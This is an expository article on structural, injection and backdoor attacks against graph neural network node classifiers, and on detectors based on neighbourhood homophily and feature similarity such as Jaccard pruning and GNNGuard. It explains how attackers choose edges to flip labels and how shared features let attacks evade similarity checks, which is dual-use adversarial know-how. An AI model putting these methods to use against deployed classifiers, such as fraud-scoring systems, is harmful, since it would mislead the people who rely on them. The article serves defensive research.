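# Detecting attacks on graph neural networks by neighbourhood agreement, and where the homophily assumption fails

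## Background: node classifiers, the attacks on them, and homophily

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that labels a node of a graph by combining the node's own features with those of the nodes linked to it. GNNs sort scientific papers by subject and pick out fraudulent accounts in payment networks. Because the label depends on the links, an attacker can often change it by adding or removing a few of them. Such tampering tends to leave a node that does not resemble its neighbourhood, the set of nodes directly linked to it, and many defences check for this mismatch. They work only to the extent that nodes that have not been attacked resemble their neighbours, a tendency called homophily.

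### Labelling a paper from its citations

The usual test case is Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers. Each paper is a node, and each citation is an edge. A paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and its class is one of seven topics, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and theory (*Graph Signal Processing*, 2020). In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model with topic labels for only 20 papers per class, 140 in all. The model predicted the topics of other papers from their words and from 5,429 citation links, which it treated as undirected.

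Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still a standard target in attack research. It works by message passing: in each layer, every node adds up its own features and those of its neighbours, and learned weights then transform the sum. With two layers the whole model fits on one line:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

X holds one row of features per node, and W₀ and W₁ are the learned weights. Â records which nodes are linked, with an extra link from each node to itself so that its own features stay in the sum. The entry of Â for two linked nodes u and v is 1/√((dᵤ+1)(dᵥ+1)), where d is a node's number of neighbours. This scaling keeps heavily cited papers from producing very large sums. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row of the result into class probabilities. Because Â appears twice, a paper's predicted label also depends on its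 neighbours' neighbours.

An example with eight invented papers shows the effect. Papers 1 to 6 are about neural networks, and papers 7 and 8 are about theory. The links are 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–7, 2–3, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–8. The only features are the words "layer" and "bound". Papers 1 to 5 contain "layer", paper 7 contains "bound", and papers 6 and 8 contain both.

Paper 7 links only to paper 1. Ignoring the learned weights, paper 7 scores 0.32 on "layer" and 0.50 on "bound" after one round of message passing. In that round, paper 1 also receives "layer" from papers 2, 3 and 4, and the second round passes some of it to paper 7. Paper 7 ends with 0.47 on "layer", a word it never uses, and 0.35 on "bound". If the classifier labels a paper as theory when its "bound" score is at least 0.8 times its "layer" score, it gets paper 7 wrong, at a ratio of 0.75, and the other seven right. This error occurs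 without an attack, but the use of neighbours' features that lets a GCN classify a whole collection from 140 labels also gives an attacker a way to influence its predictions.

All of this concerns node classification, where the model labels each node. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats graph classification as a separate task, in which the model gives one label to a whole graph. Checks on single nodes don't directly test that label.

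### What an attacker can change, and when

A structural attack adds or removes edges to make the classifier err. Jin and colleagues describe fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit so that a credit-scoring model passes them. A single change can be enough. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) targeted nodes in Cora that a GCN had classified correctly. With one change per target, Nettack, an early attack still in common use, made the GCN misclassify 29.6% of them.

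That figure is for evasion attacks, which happen after training and leave the model unchanged. Poisoning attacks alter the data before the model trains on it. When Ngo and colleagues retrained the GCN on the altered graphs, Nettack's figure rose to 33.5%.

Rewiring existing nodes is often impractical because it can require access to other people's accounts. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason recent work has moved towards injection attacks, in which attackers add nodes they control and link them to existing ones. According to Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, such an attacker chooses the features and links of their own node but cannot change the nodes around it. A detector can exploit that limit, because the attacker must either choose neighbours from the existing nodes or create new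 ones.

A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes an attacker who attaches a trigger, a small planted node or group of nodes, to some training nodes and gives those training nodes a label of the attacker's choosing. The trained model behaves normally on clean nodes but assigns the chosen label to any node that carries the trigger. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), the defender has the poisoned graph but does not know which nodes are victims, which nodes form the trigger, or which label the attacker chose.

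Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack is meant to make the classifier mislabel particular nodes, by changing either their own links and features or those of other nodes. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy.

Jin and colleagues sort attackers into three groups by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, and so trains a substitute model and attacks that. A black-box attacker sees the graph and can query the model for its outputs. An attacker in any of these groups may or may not know about the *detector*. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. A detector's success against Nettack doesn't show how well it would do against attackers who know what it checks.

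### The homophily ratio and its chance level

The most common measure of homophily is the homophily ratio h, the share of a graph's edges that join two nodes of the same class. In the eight-paper graph, six of the eight edges join papers on the same topic, so h = 0.75.

Whether 0.75 is high depends on the classes. Lim, Li and colleagues (2021), in *New Benchmarks for Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, give the reasoning: if edges ignored class altogether, the share of a node's neighbours in its own class would match that class's share of all nodes. With C classes of equal size, h would come out near 1/C. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, whose theorems tie effective attacks to changes in h, use this chance level as the dividing line. They call a graph homophilous when h is far above 1/C and heterophilous when it is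 far below, heterophily being the tendency of linked nodes to differ. Their five test graphs cover the range:

| Graph | Nodes | Classes | h | Chance level 1/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers by topic) | 2,485 | 7 | 0.804 | 0.14 |
| Pubmed (papers by topic) | 19,717 | 3 | 0.802 | 0.33 |
| Citeseer (papers by topic) | 2,110 | 6 | 0.736 | 0.17 |
| FB100 (Facebook friends by gender) | 2,032 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.50 |
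| Snap Patents (patents by grant period) | 4,562 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.20 |

The FB100 row shows almost no homophily, even though more than half of its friendships join people of the same gender. With two classes, that share is only slightly above the half expected by chance, so knowing a friend's gender barely helps predict one's own.

The Snap Patents value of 0.134 comes from a sample of 4,562 patents. For the full graph of 2.9 million, Lim and colleagues report 0.073, whereas Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, report 0.22 for nearly the same set of edges. The higher figure is almost exactly what chance would give, and the lower one is well below that. Anyone building a detector should therefore compute h on the graph they will monitor, after their own cleaning and sampling, rather than copy it from a table.

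A single ratio also doesn't show how agreement varies from node to node. Node-level homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have its class. It is 0.5 for paper 6 and zero for papers 7 and 8. The average over all eight papers is 0.66, which is lower than h because each theory paper counts as much as the well-connected paper 1. *AGS-GNN* (2024) plots node-level homophily for a homophilous and a heterophilous graph and finds that both contain nodes that agree with their neighbours and nodes that do not. A detector checks nodes one at a time, so this variation matters more for detection than the average does.

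### Correcting for unequal classes

The chance level is 1/C only when the classes are equal in size, which they are not in fraud data. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of a graph in which 98% of the nodes belong to one class and the edges are entirely random, yet the expected h is 0.96.

Adjusted homophily, which Platonov and colleagues recommend, subtracts what chance would produce:

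adjusted homophily = (h − B) / (1 − B), where B = Σₖ (Dₖ / 2E)²

E is the number of edges, and Dₖ is the number of edge ends at nodes of class k. B is the expected share of same-class edges if the edges were rewired at random while every node kept the same number of them. A perfectly homophilous graph scores 1, and a random one scores about 0 regardless of class sizes.

In the eight-paper graph, 14 of the 16 edge ends are at neural-network papers and 2 are at theory papers, so B = (14/16)² + (2/16)² = 0.78. Adjusted homophily is (0.75 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about −0.14, which means the graph is slightly less homophilous than expected by chance, even though three quarters of its edges join papers of the same class.

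The same reversal happens in real data. Platonov and colleagues find that a two-class dataset called questions has an h of 0.84 but an adjusted homophily of 0.02. For Cora, the correction only lowers the value from 0.81 to 0.77. YelpChi, a graph of hotel and restaurant reviews with fake reviews as one class, has an h of 0.773 but a class homophily of 0.052. Class homophily, a corrected measure devised by Lim and colleagues, compares each class's homophily with its share of the nodes and counts only the positive differences. It does not correct for some classes having more links per node than others, and on the eight-paper graph it gives 0.11 where adjusted homophily gives −0.14.

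Adjusted homophily also has faults. Its lowest possible value varies from graph to graph, and when it is low, adding an edge between two different classes can raise it. Platonov and colleagues prove that this cannot happen above 0.5. Mironov and Prokhorenkova offer a replacement, unbiased homophily, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for random edges. Its simple form has an exception for graphs in which only one class has internal edges. The eight-paper graph is one of these, since its two theory papers do not cite each other, and it scores −1, as if no edge joined nodes of the same class. This exception could easily matter for a graph with a few scattered fraudsters. Adjusted homophily is still more common. *ASEHybrid* (2026), for instance, uses it because raw values depend heavily on the number and balance of classes.

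Label informativeness, also from Platonov and colleagues, is the fraction of the uncertainty about a node's class that disappears once a neighbour's class is known. It does not measure homophily, since it can be high even in a graph where linked nodes always have different classes, provided that they differ in a regular way.

### Agreement of labels, of predictions and of features

Every measure so far uses the nodes' true classes, which a defender rarely has. In Kipf and Welling's setting, 140 of Cora's 2,708 papers have labels. If those papers are scattered at random, only about 14 of the 5,429 citations join two labelled papers. That is far too few to check individual nodes, and even an estimate of h from them would be unreliable. Published values of h for Cora use labels that a defender would not have. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has also set some of the labels the defender does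 have.

Predicted classes are available for every node, so a defender can check whether a node's prediction matches its neighbours' predictions. But agreement between predicted classes can differ greatly from agreement between true classes. Zhu and colleagues examined the edges that Nettack added in successful attacks on FB100. All of them joined nodes with different predicted classes, but only half joined nodes with different true classes.

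Features are also visible, and comparing them requires neither labels nor a trained classifier. Bayram and Cordy compare a node with its context, which is essentially the mean of its neighbours' features. Zheng, Luan and Chen (2024) point out in *What Is Missing In Homophily?* that the usual homophily measures leave out features. They add that feature similarity partly reflects label agreement, since a node's features depend on its class. The overlap is only partial, so a graph can be heterophilous in its labels and homophilous in its features, or the reverse.

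The eight papers show all three. The last column below gives the cosine between a paper's features and its context. The cosine is 1 when the two have the same mix of words and 0 when they have no words in common.

| Paper | True class | Predicted class | Neighbours | Share with same true class | Share with same predicted class | Feature cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neural | neural | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 |
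| 2 | neural | neural | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | neural | neural | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | neural | neural | 1, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | neural | neural | 4, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 6 | neural | neural | 5, 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 7 | theory | neural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | theory | theory | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | | | | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Papers 7 and 8 each have a single neighbour, whose true label is the other class. Paper 7 still looks ordinary when judged by predictions, because message passing has already changed its predicted label to match its neighbour's. Paper 8 looks ordinary when judged by features, because it shares its vocabulary with paper 6. Any of these columns could serve as an agreement score, a measure of how well a node matches its neighbourhood that triggers an alarm when it is low, but different columns would flag different papers.

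The defender also can't trust a quantity just because it is observable. The attacker may already have changed the features and edges the defender sees, and any errors in them carry over into the predictions.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector flags a node when its agreement score falls below a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked nodes that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean nodes that it flags. All eight papers are clean. With a threshold of 0.5 on the feature cosine, the detector flags only paper 7, so its FPR is 1/8 = 12.5%. With the same threshold on predicted-class agreement, it flags only paper 8, so the FPR is the same.

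AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, so it evaluates a score without fixing one threshold. It equals the chance that a random attacked node looks more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose one attacked paper elsewhere in the collection has a feature cosine of 0.6. It looks more suspicious than seven of the eight clean papers, so the AUROC is 0.875. But at the threshold of 0.5 the detector misses this paper, so the detector's TPR is zero.

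## Why an effective attack makes a node disagree with its neighbours

In a simple example, a node of class A has three neighbours, all of class A. Every class-A node has the features (1, 0) and every class-B node has (0, 1). The classifier averages the node's features with those of its neighbours and picks the class with the larger share. Class A has a share of 4/4 here, so the classifier labels the node A.

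An attacker who wants the label B cannot get it by deleting edges or adding class-A neighbours, because the average of any number of A nodes is (1, 0). Adding class-B neighbours lowers A's share to 4/5, 4/6, 4/7 and then 4/8, which is a tie. The fifth lowers it to 4/9, and the label flips. The node now has eight neighbours, three of which share its class, so its node-level homophily has dropped from 1 to 3/8.

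The attacker could not have avoided that drop, because this classifier's output depends only on the mix of classes in the neighbourhood. Any edge change that moves the average towards B also makes the neighbourhood less like the node.

Deletions start to matter when the neighbourhood is already mixed. If a class-A node has three class-A neighbours and one class-B neighbour, A's share is 4/5, counting the node itself. Deleting a class-A neighbour lowers it to 3/4, while adding a second class-B neighbour lowers it to 4/6. Both changes reduce the node's homophily, but the addition reduces it more whenever A has a clear majority. An attacker also has only a handful of edges to delete at a typical node, but can link it to thousands of other nodes.

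### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer GNN. They measure an attack by its attack loss, which is the target's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the true class. The loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. Their setting is an idealised one:

- A node's features depend only on its class. They are a one-hot vector like the ones above, mixed with a constant background, and a parameter p sets the strength of the class signal.
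- A share h of every node's neighbours belongs to the node's own class, and the rest divide evenly among the other C − 1 classes.
- The model averages each node with its neighbours twice and then applies one weight matrix. It has no ReLU or other nonlinearity.
- The target, the training nodes and the direct neighbours of both all have the same degree d (number of neighbours). The training set contains at least one node from each class.
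- After training, the attacker makes a single change that involves the target and one other node, which Zhu and colleagues call the gambit. The gambit has degree dₐ, and the model classifies it correctly.

Theorem 1 states that when h is at least the chance level 1/C, a change to the graph raises the attack loss only if it increases heterophily. The attacker does this by removing an edge or path between the target and a node of its own class, or by adding one between the target and a node of another class. The theorem also states that changing the target's own edges raises the loss more than changing edges further away.

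### Why the loss rises only with heterophily

The argument is easiest to follow through one quantity, the lead that a node's own class has over any other class. Call this lead 1 in the raw features. (Strictly it is p, but p cancels out.) Averaging a node with its k neighbours shrinks the lead, because some of the neighbours belong to other classes. What remains is

g(k) = (C − 1 + k(hC − 1)) / ((C − 1)(k + 1))

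With seven classes, h = 0.8 and four neighbours, roughly the values for Cora, g(d) is 0.81. After two rounds of averaging, the lead is g(d)². The trained weights scale this lead back up to 1, so the attack loss on the clean graph is −1.

Now link the target, of class A, to a gambit of class B. The gambit's raw features reach the target in the first round, and the target keeps a fraction 1/(d+1) of them in the second. The gambit's averaged features, in which B has a lead of g(dₐ), also reach the target in the second round. If w is the weight that the averaging gives to the new neighbour, the attack loss rises by

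w · (1/(d+1) + g(dₐ)) / g(d)²

When h is at least 1/C, hC − 1 is non-negative, so g and the whole expression are positive. Adding a class-A neighbour would contribute the same amount in A's favour and lower the loss. Deleting an edge removes the neighbour's existing contribution, so the attacker gains by deleting an edge to a class-A neighbour but not one to a class-B neighbour. When h is below the chance level of 1/C, g can be negative, and these effects can then reverse for well-connected nodes.

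If the attacker instead links the gambit to one of the target's neighbours, the gambit's raw features still reach the target through that neighbour, but its averaged features don't, because they would need a third round. The g(dₐ) part therefore drops out. In the Cora-like case, with four neighbours each and w = 1/5, the direct edge raises the loss by 0.31 and the indirect one by 0.06. In their proof, Zhu and colleagues instead keep the g(dₐ) part in the indirect case and drop the other part, and they take w from the gambit's degree, where a plain average would use the target's. Neither choice changes the signs or the order.

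A rise of 0.31 takes the loss from −1 to −0.69, which doesn't change the label. The theorem is about changes that push a prediction in the wrong direction, and a typical node in this idealised Cora would need about four of them to flip. Real nodes vary, and those already near the boundary flip after one.

Direct changes also work better in experiments on real graphs. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack and compared a direct version with an indirect one that could change only five of the target's neighbours. Both could make two more changes than the target had neighbours. On their version of Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before any attack. When retrained on the altered graph, it classified 67% correctly after the indirect attack and 1% after the direct one.

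### What the assumptions leave out

The theorem applies to evasion attacks, which alter the graph after training and so do not affect the model's weights as poisoning would. It does not cover untargeted attacks or changes to features, and it considers only one change at a time.

In the averaging example, deleting edges did nothing, but in the theorem, deleting a class-A neighbour hurts exactly as much as adding a class-B one. The results differ because the proof also simplifies by holding the averaging weights fixed, whereas a true average would give the remaining nodes more weight after a deletion. The example therefore gives reason to expect more additions than deletions, but the theorem does not.

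The condition on the gambit also matters, because a node whose true class is A but whose features look like class B's is as useful to the attacker as a real B node. Linking it to a class-A target raises homophily measured by true labels but still damages the target's prediction. A defender who computes homophily from true labels can therefore miss effective attacks on graphs where the classifier makes many mistakes.

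For a detector, the most important assumption is that features depend only on class, so two nodes have identical features exactly when they share a label. Real features often vary within a class and overlap between classes.

### Nettack on three citation graphs

Nettack starts by training a substitute model, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity. It then computes how much adding or removing each allowed edge would raise the substitute's loss on the target, makes the change that raises it most, and repeats until it has used up its budget. To make the changes hard to notice, Zügner and colleagues also made Nettack preserve the distribution of node degrees and, when it changes features, which words tend to occur together. Neither condition concerns whether linked nodes resemble each other, so any pattern in the agreement between the target and its new neighbours comes mainly from choosing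 changes that raise the loss.

Zhu and colleagues allowed Nettack one change per target, to match the theorem. They drew three sets of 60 random targets on each graph and counted the effective attacks on nodes that a GCN had classified correctly before the attack.

| Graph | Effective attacks | Share that added an edge | Share that raised heterophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.33% | 100% |
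| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% |

Of 424 effective attacks, one deleted an edge and the rest each added one. Every attack raised heterophily, whether measured by the true labels or by the classes a GCN predicted on the clean graph. Every attack also changed an edge connected directly to the target node, as expected from the theorem's comparison of direct and indirect changes.

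The table's "effective" attacks probably include some that weakened a prediction without changing the label. The counts are close to the number of targets that a GCN gets right on the clean graph (153 of 180 on Pubmed, for example), and single changes rarely flip nearly every node. This interpretation fits the theorem, which is also about the loss.

The test is not fully independent of the theorem, because Nettack picks its edges by maximising the loss of a linear two-layer model, the same kind of model the theorem is about. The results show that the conclusion holds on these three graphs despite uneven degrees, mixed neighbourhoods and real word features. They are weaker evidence about attacks that search in other ways.

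*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which predates the theorem, examined other attacks, namely Nettack and several that follow the classifier's gradients. All of them tended to add edges more than remove them, and to link the target to nodes with different features and labels. Wu and colleagues compared features using the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number of words that appear in either. On a version of Cora, a gradient attack on nodes that a GCN had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8 greatly increased the number of neighbours with which these nodes had little in common.

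Wu and colleagues give the example of a paper numbered 200, which had three neighbours. Nettack removed its link to a paper with a Jaccard similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with it. Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes.

In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the features of the two nodes joined by each edge under the Min-Max attack. They again found that attacks on homophilous graphs add edges between dissimilar nodes, but they saw the opposite on heterophilous graphs.

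Injection attacks increase the disagreement further, because the attacker chooses the new node's features as well as its links. In a citation graph, an injected paper need not share even the ordinary vocabulary that a real paper on another topic has in common with the target. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) start from an edge that an ordinary attacker would add between a target and some other node. They replace it with an injected node linked to both, whose features have the same effect on the target's prediction. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage. Chen and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that no step of this adjustment makes the injected node more similar to the target. Unless the attacker prevents this, the target therefore matches its neighbourhood even less than it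 would after an edge change.

### Low agreement does not imply an attack

Zhu and colleagues warn that the converse of the theorem is false, because many changes lower homophily without being effective attacks. Low homophily is therefore not enough to conclude that a node has probably been attacked.

In the averaging example, suppose there are seven classes and the attacker's five new neighbours come one from each of five classes other than A, instead of all from B. Node-level homophily still falls from 1 to 3/8, but A now has four of the nine votes and no other class has more than one, so the predicted label doesn't change. A detector that uses only homophily gives the node the same score in both cases, although only the attack with neighbours from B makes its label wrong.

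Zügner and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They compared Nettack with a baseline that makes the same number of changes but links the target to random nodes of other classes. On Cora, the GCN still classified 61% of the targets correctly under the baseline, compared with 1% under Nettack. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since Nettack could change words as well as edges, but the gap is far too large for the fall in homophily alone to explain, and the attacker's choice of nodes matters a great deal.

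Disagreement between neighbours may not make classification harder. In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a graph with two classes in which every edge joins nodes of different classes. Averaging over the neighbours swaps the two classes' features, and a classifier can learn the swapped version without error. They argue that a GCN needs nodes of the same class to have similar neighbourhoods, even if those neighbourhoods consistently differ from the nodes themselves. On the Chameleon dataset, where h is only 0.23, a well-tuned GCN reached 68% accuracy, compared with 48% for a model that ignored the links.

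An attack can also lower a node's agreement with its neighbours without making that agreement low. The theorem compares the graph before and after a change, but a detector usually has only the current graph. If a Cora paper has four neighbours, all on its own topic, adding an edge to a paper on another topic lowers its node-level homophily from 1 to 0.8, the same as the homophily ratio of Cora as a whole. Papers 7 and 8 in the eight-paper graph have a homophily of zero even though nobody has attacked them. A defender with a trusted earlier copy of the graph could look for the fall directly, and would be in a much better position than one who has to judge the level.

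Even when an attack flips a node's predicted label, the new label may be correct. After the five class-B additions in the opening example, most of the node's neighbours belong to B. If links help determine a node's class, B may now be the right answer. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* studies this using contextual stochastic block models, which generate random graphs whose links and features follow known probabilities for each class. One can therefore calculate a node's most probable class after a change. The changes that researchers commonly allow an attacker include some that alter the correct answer, partly because most nodes have so few edges. In those cases, a GNN that keeps the old label is wrong. Some attacks counted as successful in benchmarks may therefore have, in effect, changed the node's class.

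### Different labels, similar features

A defender rarely has the true labels, so many detectors compare features instead. In the idealised setting of Theorem 1, this makes no difference. Outside that setting, the attacker needs neighbours that differ from the target only in the features the classifier gives weight to.

Suppose that every paper in the graph, including the class-A node, also contains the same eight common words. The classifier gives these words no weight, so the five class-B neighbours still flip the label, and node-level homophily still falls to 3/8. The cosine between the node's features and its context falls from 1 to 0.51 with the one-hot features alone, but only to 0.96 with the shared words included. A detector with a threshold of 0.5, or even 0.9, then misses the attack. Giving common words less weight would help, but the defender has to know which words those are.

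In real data, even genuine neighbours may have so little in common that an attack cannot reduce their agreement much. Nettack removed the link between paper 200 and one of its *similar* neighbours, and their Jaccard similarity was 0.113. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan and Chen (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between nodes and the combined features of their neighbours under four backdoor attacks. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attach trigger nodes to their targets, while SPEAR hides its trigger in the targets' own features and leaves the links unchanged.

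| Graph | Clean nodes | GTA targets | UGBA targets | DPGBA targets | SPEAR targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Pubmed | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Flickr | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.81–0.83 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The attacked nodes have the lower average in every cell, which agrees with Pan and Chen's theorem on effective backdoor attacks, but the size of the gap varies by dataset. About 80% of Cora's edges join papers on the same topic, yet its clean papers have an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 with their neighbourhoods. The attacks lower that average by roughly 0.03 to 0.06, and individual clean papers can easily differ from one another by more than that. SPEAR's targets stand out clearly on OGB-arxiv, but on Flickr the same attack lowers the average by about 0.01, which a threshold on this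 score is unlikely to detect.

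## Scoring agreement from features and predictions

The agreement score that needs the least computation compares the features of two linked nodes, and a defender can calculate it before doing anything else with the graph. Scores that use predicted classes need more computation because someone has to train a classifier first, but they aren't affected by feature differences that don't matter for the label.

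### Word overlap along an edge

For features that are either present or absent, such as the words in a paper, the usual choice is the Jaccard similarity J, which Wu and colleagues used. It is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose one paper contains 18 words from Cora's vocabulary, another contains 20, and they share 4. Then J = 4 / (4 + 14 + 16) = 0.12. This low value is about the same as the 0.113 between paper 200 and the neighbour that Nettack disconnected for being too similar.

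The formula leaves out words that neither paper contains. If it counted them, the two papers would agree on 1,403 of Cora's 1,433 words, or 98%, almost entirely because neither uses most of the vocabulary.

Numeric features need another measure, usually cosine similarity, which also works on binary features but gives different values. For the same two papers it is 4/√(18 × 20) = 0.21, so a threshold chosen for one measure does not carry over to the other.

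Wu and colleagues arrived at their defence through an experiment on a single paper that a GCN classified correctly with great confidence. After they attacked the paper with Nettack, the GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. They then let the GCN learn a weight for each edge during training, and it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The model had learned low weights for most of the edges between papers with little in common, and the attack had added every edge at this paper that had a similarity of zero.

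This suggested that the learned weights were unnecessary. Wu and colleagues deleted every edge whose endpoints had a Jaccard similarity of zero before training, which takes one pass over the edges. In unoptimised Python, this step added 7.5 seconds to the training time on Cora and 3.8 seconds on Citeseer.

The method was tested on 40 target nodes per graph, chosen to include very confident and very unconfident predictions, and the GCN was retrained after each attack. FGSM, JSMA and IG-JSMA are attacks that follow the classifier's gradients. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly.

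| Attack | Cora, no pruning | Cora, pruning | Citeseer, no pruning | Citeseer, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

On the clean graphs, pruning changed accuracy from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues excluded training runs with unusually low accuracy from these figures.

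These were striking results in 2019 for such a simple rule, but they measure classification accuracy, not how well the rule detects attacks. In the eight-paper graph, the only edge with a similarity of zero is 1–7. Deleting it leaves paper 7 with only its own features, so the classifier correctly labels it as theory, and the other seven labels don't change. Pruning has improved accuracy by deleting a genuine citation, which a detector that flagged every deleted edge would have wrongly reported as an attack. Unchanged accuracy on a clean graph therefore doesn't imply a low false positive rate.

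Pruning at zero assumes that the target shares at least one feature with each honest neighbour and none with the attacker's neighbours. The first assumption fails on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs that Wu and colleagues also attacked. It has no features, so they gave each blog a unique indicator. Every pair of blogs then has a similarity of zero, and the rule would delete every edge. Wu and colleagues tested the defence only on the two graphs with real features. The second assumption fails in the averaging example with eight common words, where the target has a similarity of 8/10 with each of the attacker's class-B neighbours and the rule deletes nothing. On heterophilous graphs, stricter thresholds also cut many edges needed for classification.

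### GNNGuard: weighting edges during message passing

Pruning before training treats each edge as either genuine or fake. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) instead gives each edge a weight based on similarity and recomputes it in every layer of the network. The method was designed to defend against poisoning and can be added to most GNNs.

In each layer, GNNGuard takes the cosine s(u, v) between the current representations of node u and each neighbour v. In the first layer, these representations are the raw features. In later layers, they are features that the network has already averaged and transformed. GNNGuard then converts the cosines into weights:

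α(u, v) = [s(u, v) / Σ s(u, w)] × N/(N + 1) for a neighbour v

α(u, u) = 1/(N + 1) for the node itself

The sum runs over all neighbours w of u, and N is the number of neighbours with a nonzero cosine. In the eight-paper graph, paper 6 has a cosine of 0.71 with paper 5 and 1 with paper 8. Its weights are therefore 0.28 for paper 5, 0.39 for paper 8 and 0.33 for itself. Paper 8 has only one neighbour, so the same edge has a weight of 0.5 when computed for paper 8.

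A small learned function takes both weights of an edge and cuts the edge if the result is below a user-set threshold P₀. Cutting many edges in one layer can make training unstable, so each layer blends its new weights with those of the previous layer in a learned proportion.

Because the weights are relative, a node with a single neighbour gives that neighbour a weight of 0.5 whether their cosine similarity is 1 or 0.05. In that case, only the pruning step can remove a suspicious neighbour.

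Common words weaken GNNGuard's weighting too. In the averaging example with one-hot features, the attacker's five class-B neighbours have a cosine of zero with the target, so GNNGuard gives them no weight and the label returns to A. With the eight common words included, the cosine is 8/9, and the weighting raises A's share only from 0.44 to 0.47. The label stays wrong unless the pruning step cuts the attacker's edges. A deeper network might do better, because its later layers compare representations in which the classifier has already discounted the common words.

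Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard with five GNNs on four datasets, against three earlier defences. In their abstract they report an average improvement of 15.3% over those defences, but in their introduction they give the same figure as the maximum. The paper was accepted at NeurIPS 2020, where the meta-reviewer called the method simple yet effective but said the main concern was that it works only on homophilous graphs. Zhang and Zitnik replied that on other graphs one can compare the nodes' structural roles instead, which the meta-reviewer considered another assumption about the graph. One of the reviewers also objected that they had not tried an adaptive attack.

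Practical versions can be simpler than the original. *Source code for graphwar.defense.gnnguard*, from the open-source library GreatX, sets every cosine similarity below 0.1 to zero by default. For two papers of 18 words each, this keeps the edge if they share two words (0.11) and cuts it if they share only one (0.06). On a graph with short texts, this default could remove many genuine edges, so it is worth counting how many it cuts before relying on it.

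### From edges to nodes

To flag nodes, a detector must combine the similarities of each node's edges into one number. *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) scored each node by the average Jaccard similarity over its edges. On four citation graphs attacked with Nettack, this score had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.79. That is clearly better than guessing, but much less impressive than the recovery in accuracy that Wu and colleagues had reported with the same similarity. Part of the reason is that unattacked papers differ widely in how many words they share with their neighbours. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single bad edge. If a paper has 19 neighbours with a similarity of 0.12 and the attacker adds one with a similarity of zero, the average only falls to 0.114.

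The alternative is to compare a node's features with its context, the mean of its neighbours' features. Bayram and Cordy included such a score in their 2026 tests as a baseline for a learned detector. They flipped the sign of the context for each feature on which nodes and their neighbours tend to have opposite values. The score is the cosine between the node's features and this adjusted context, and only the signs have to be fitted.

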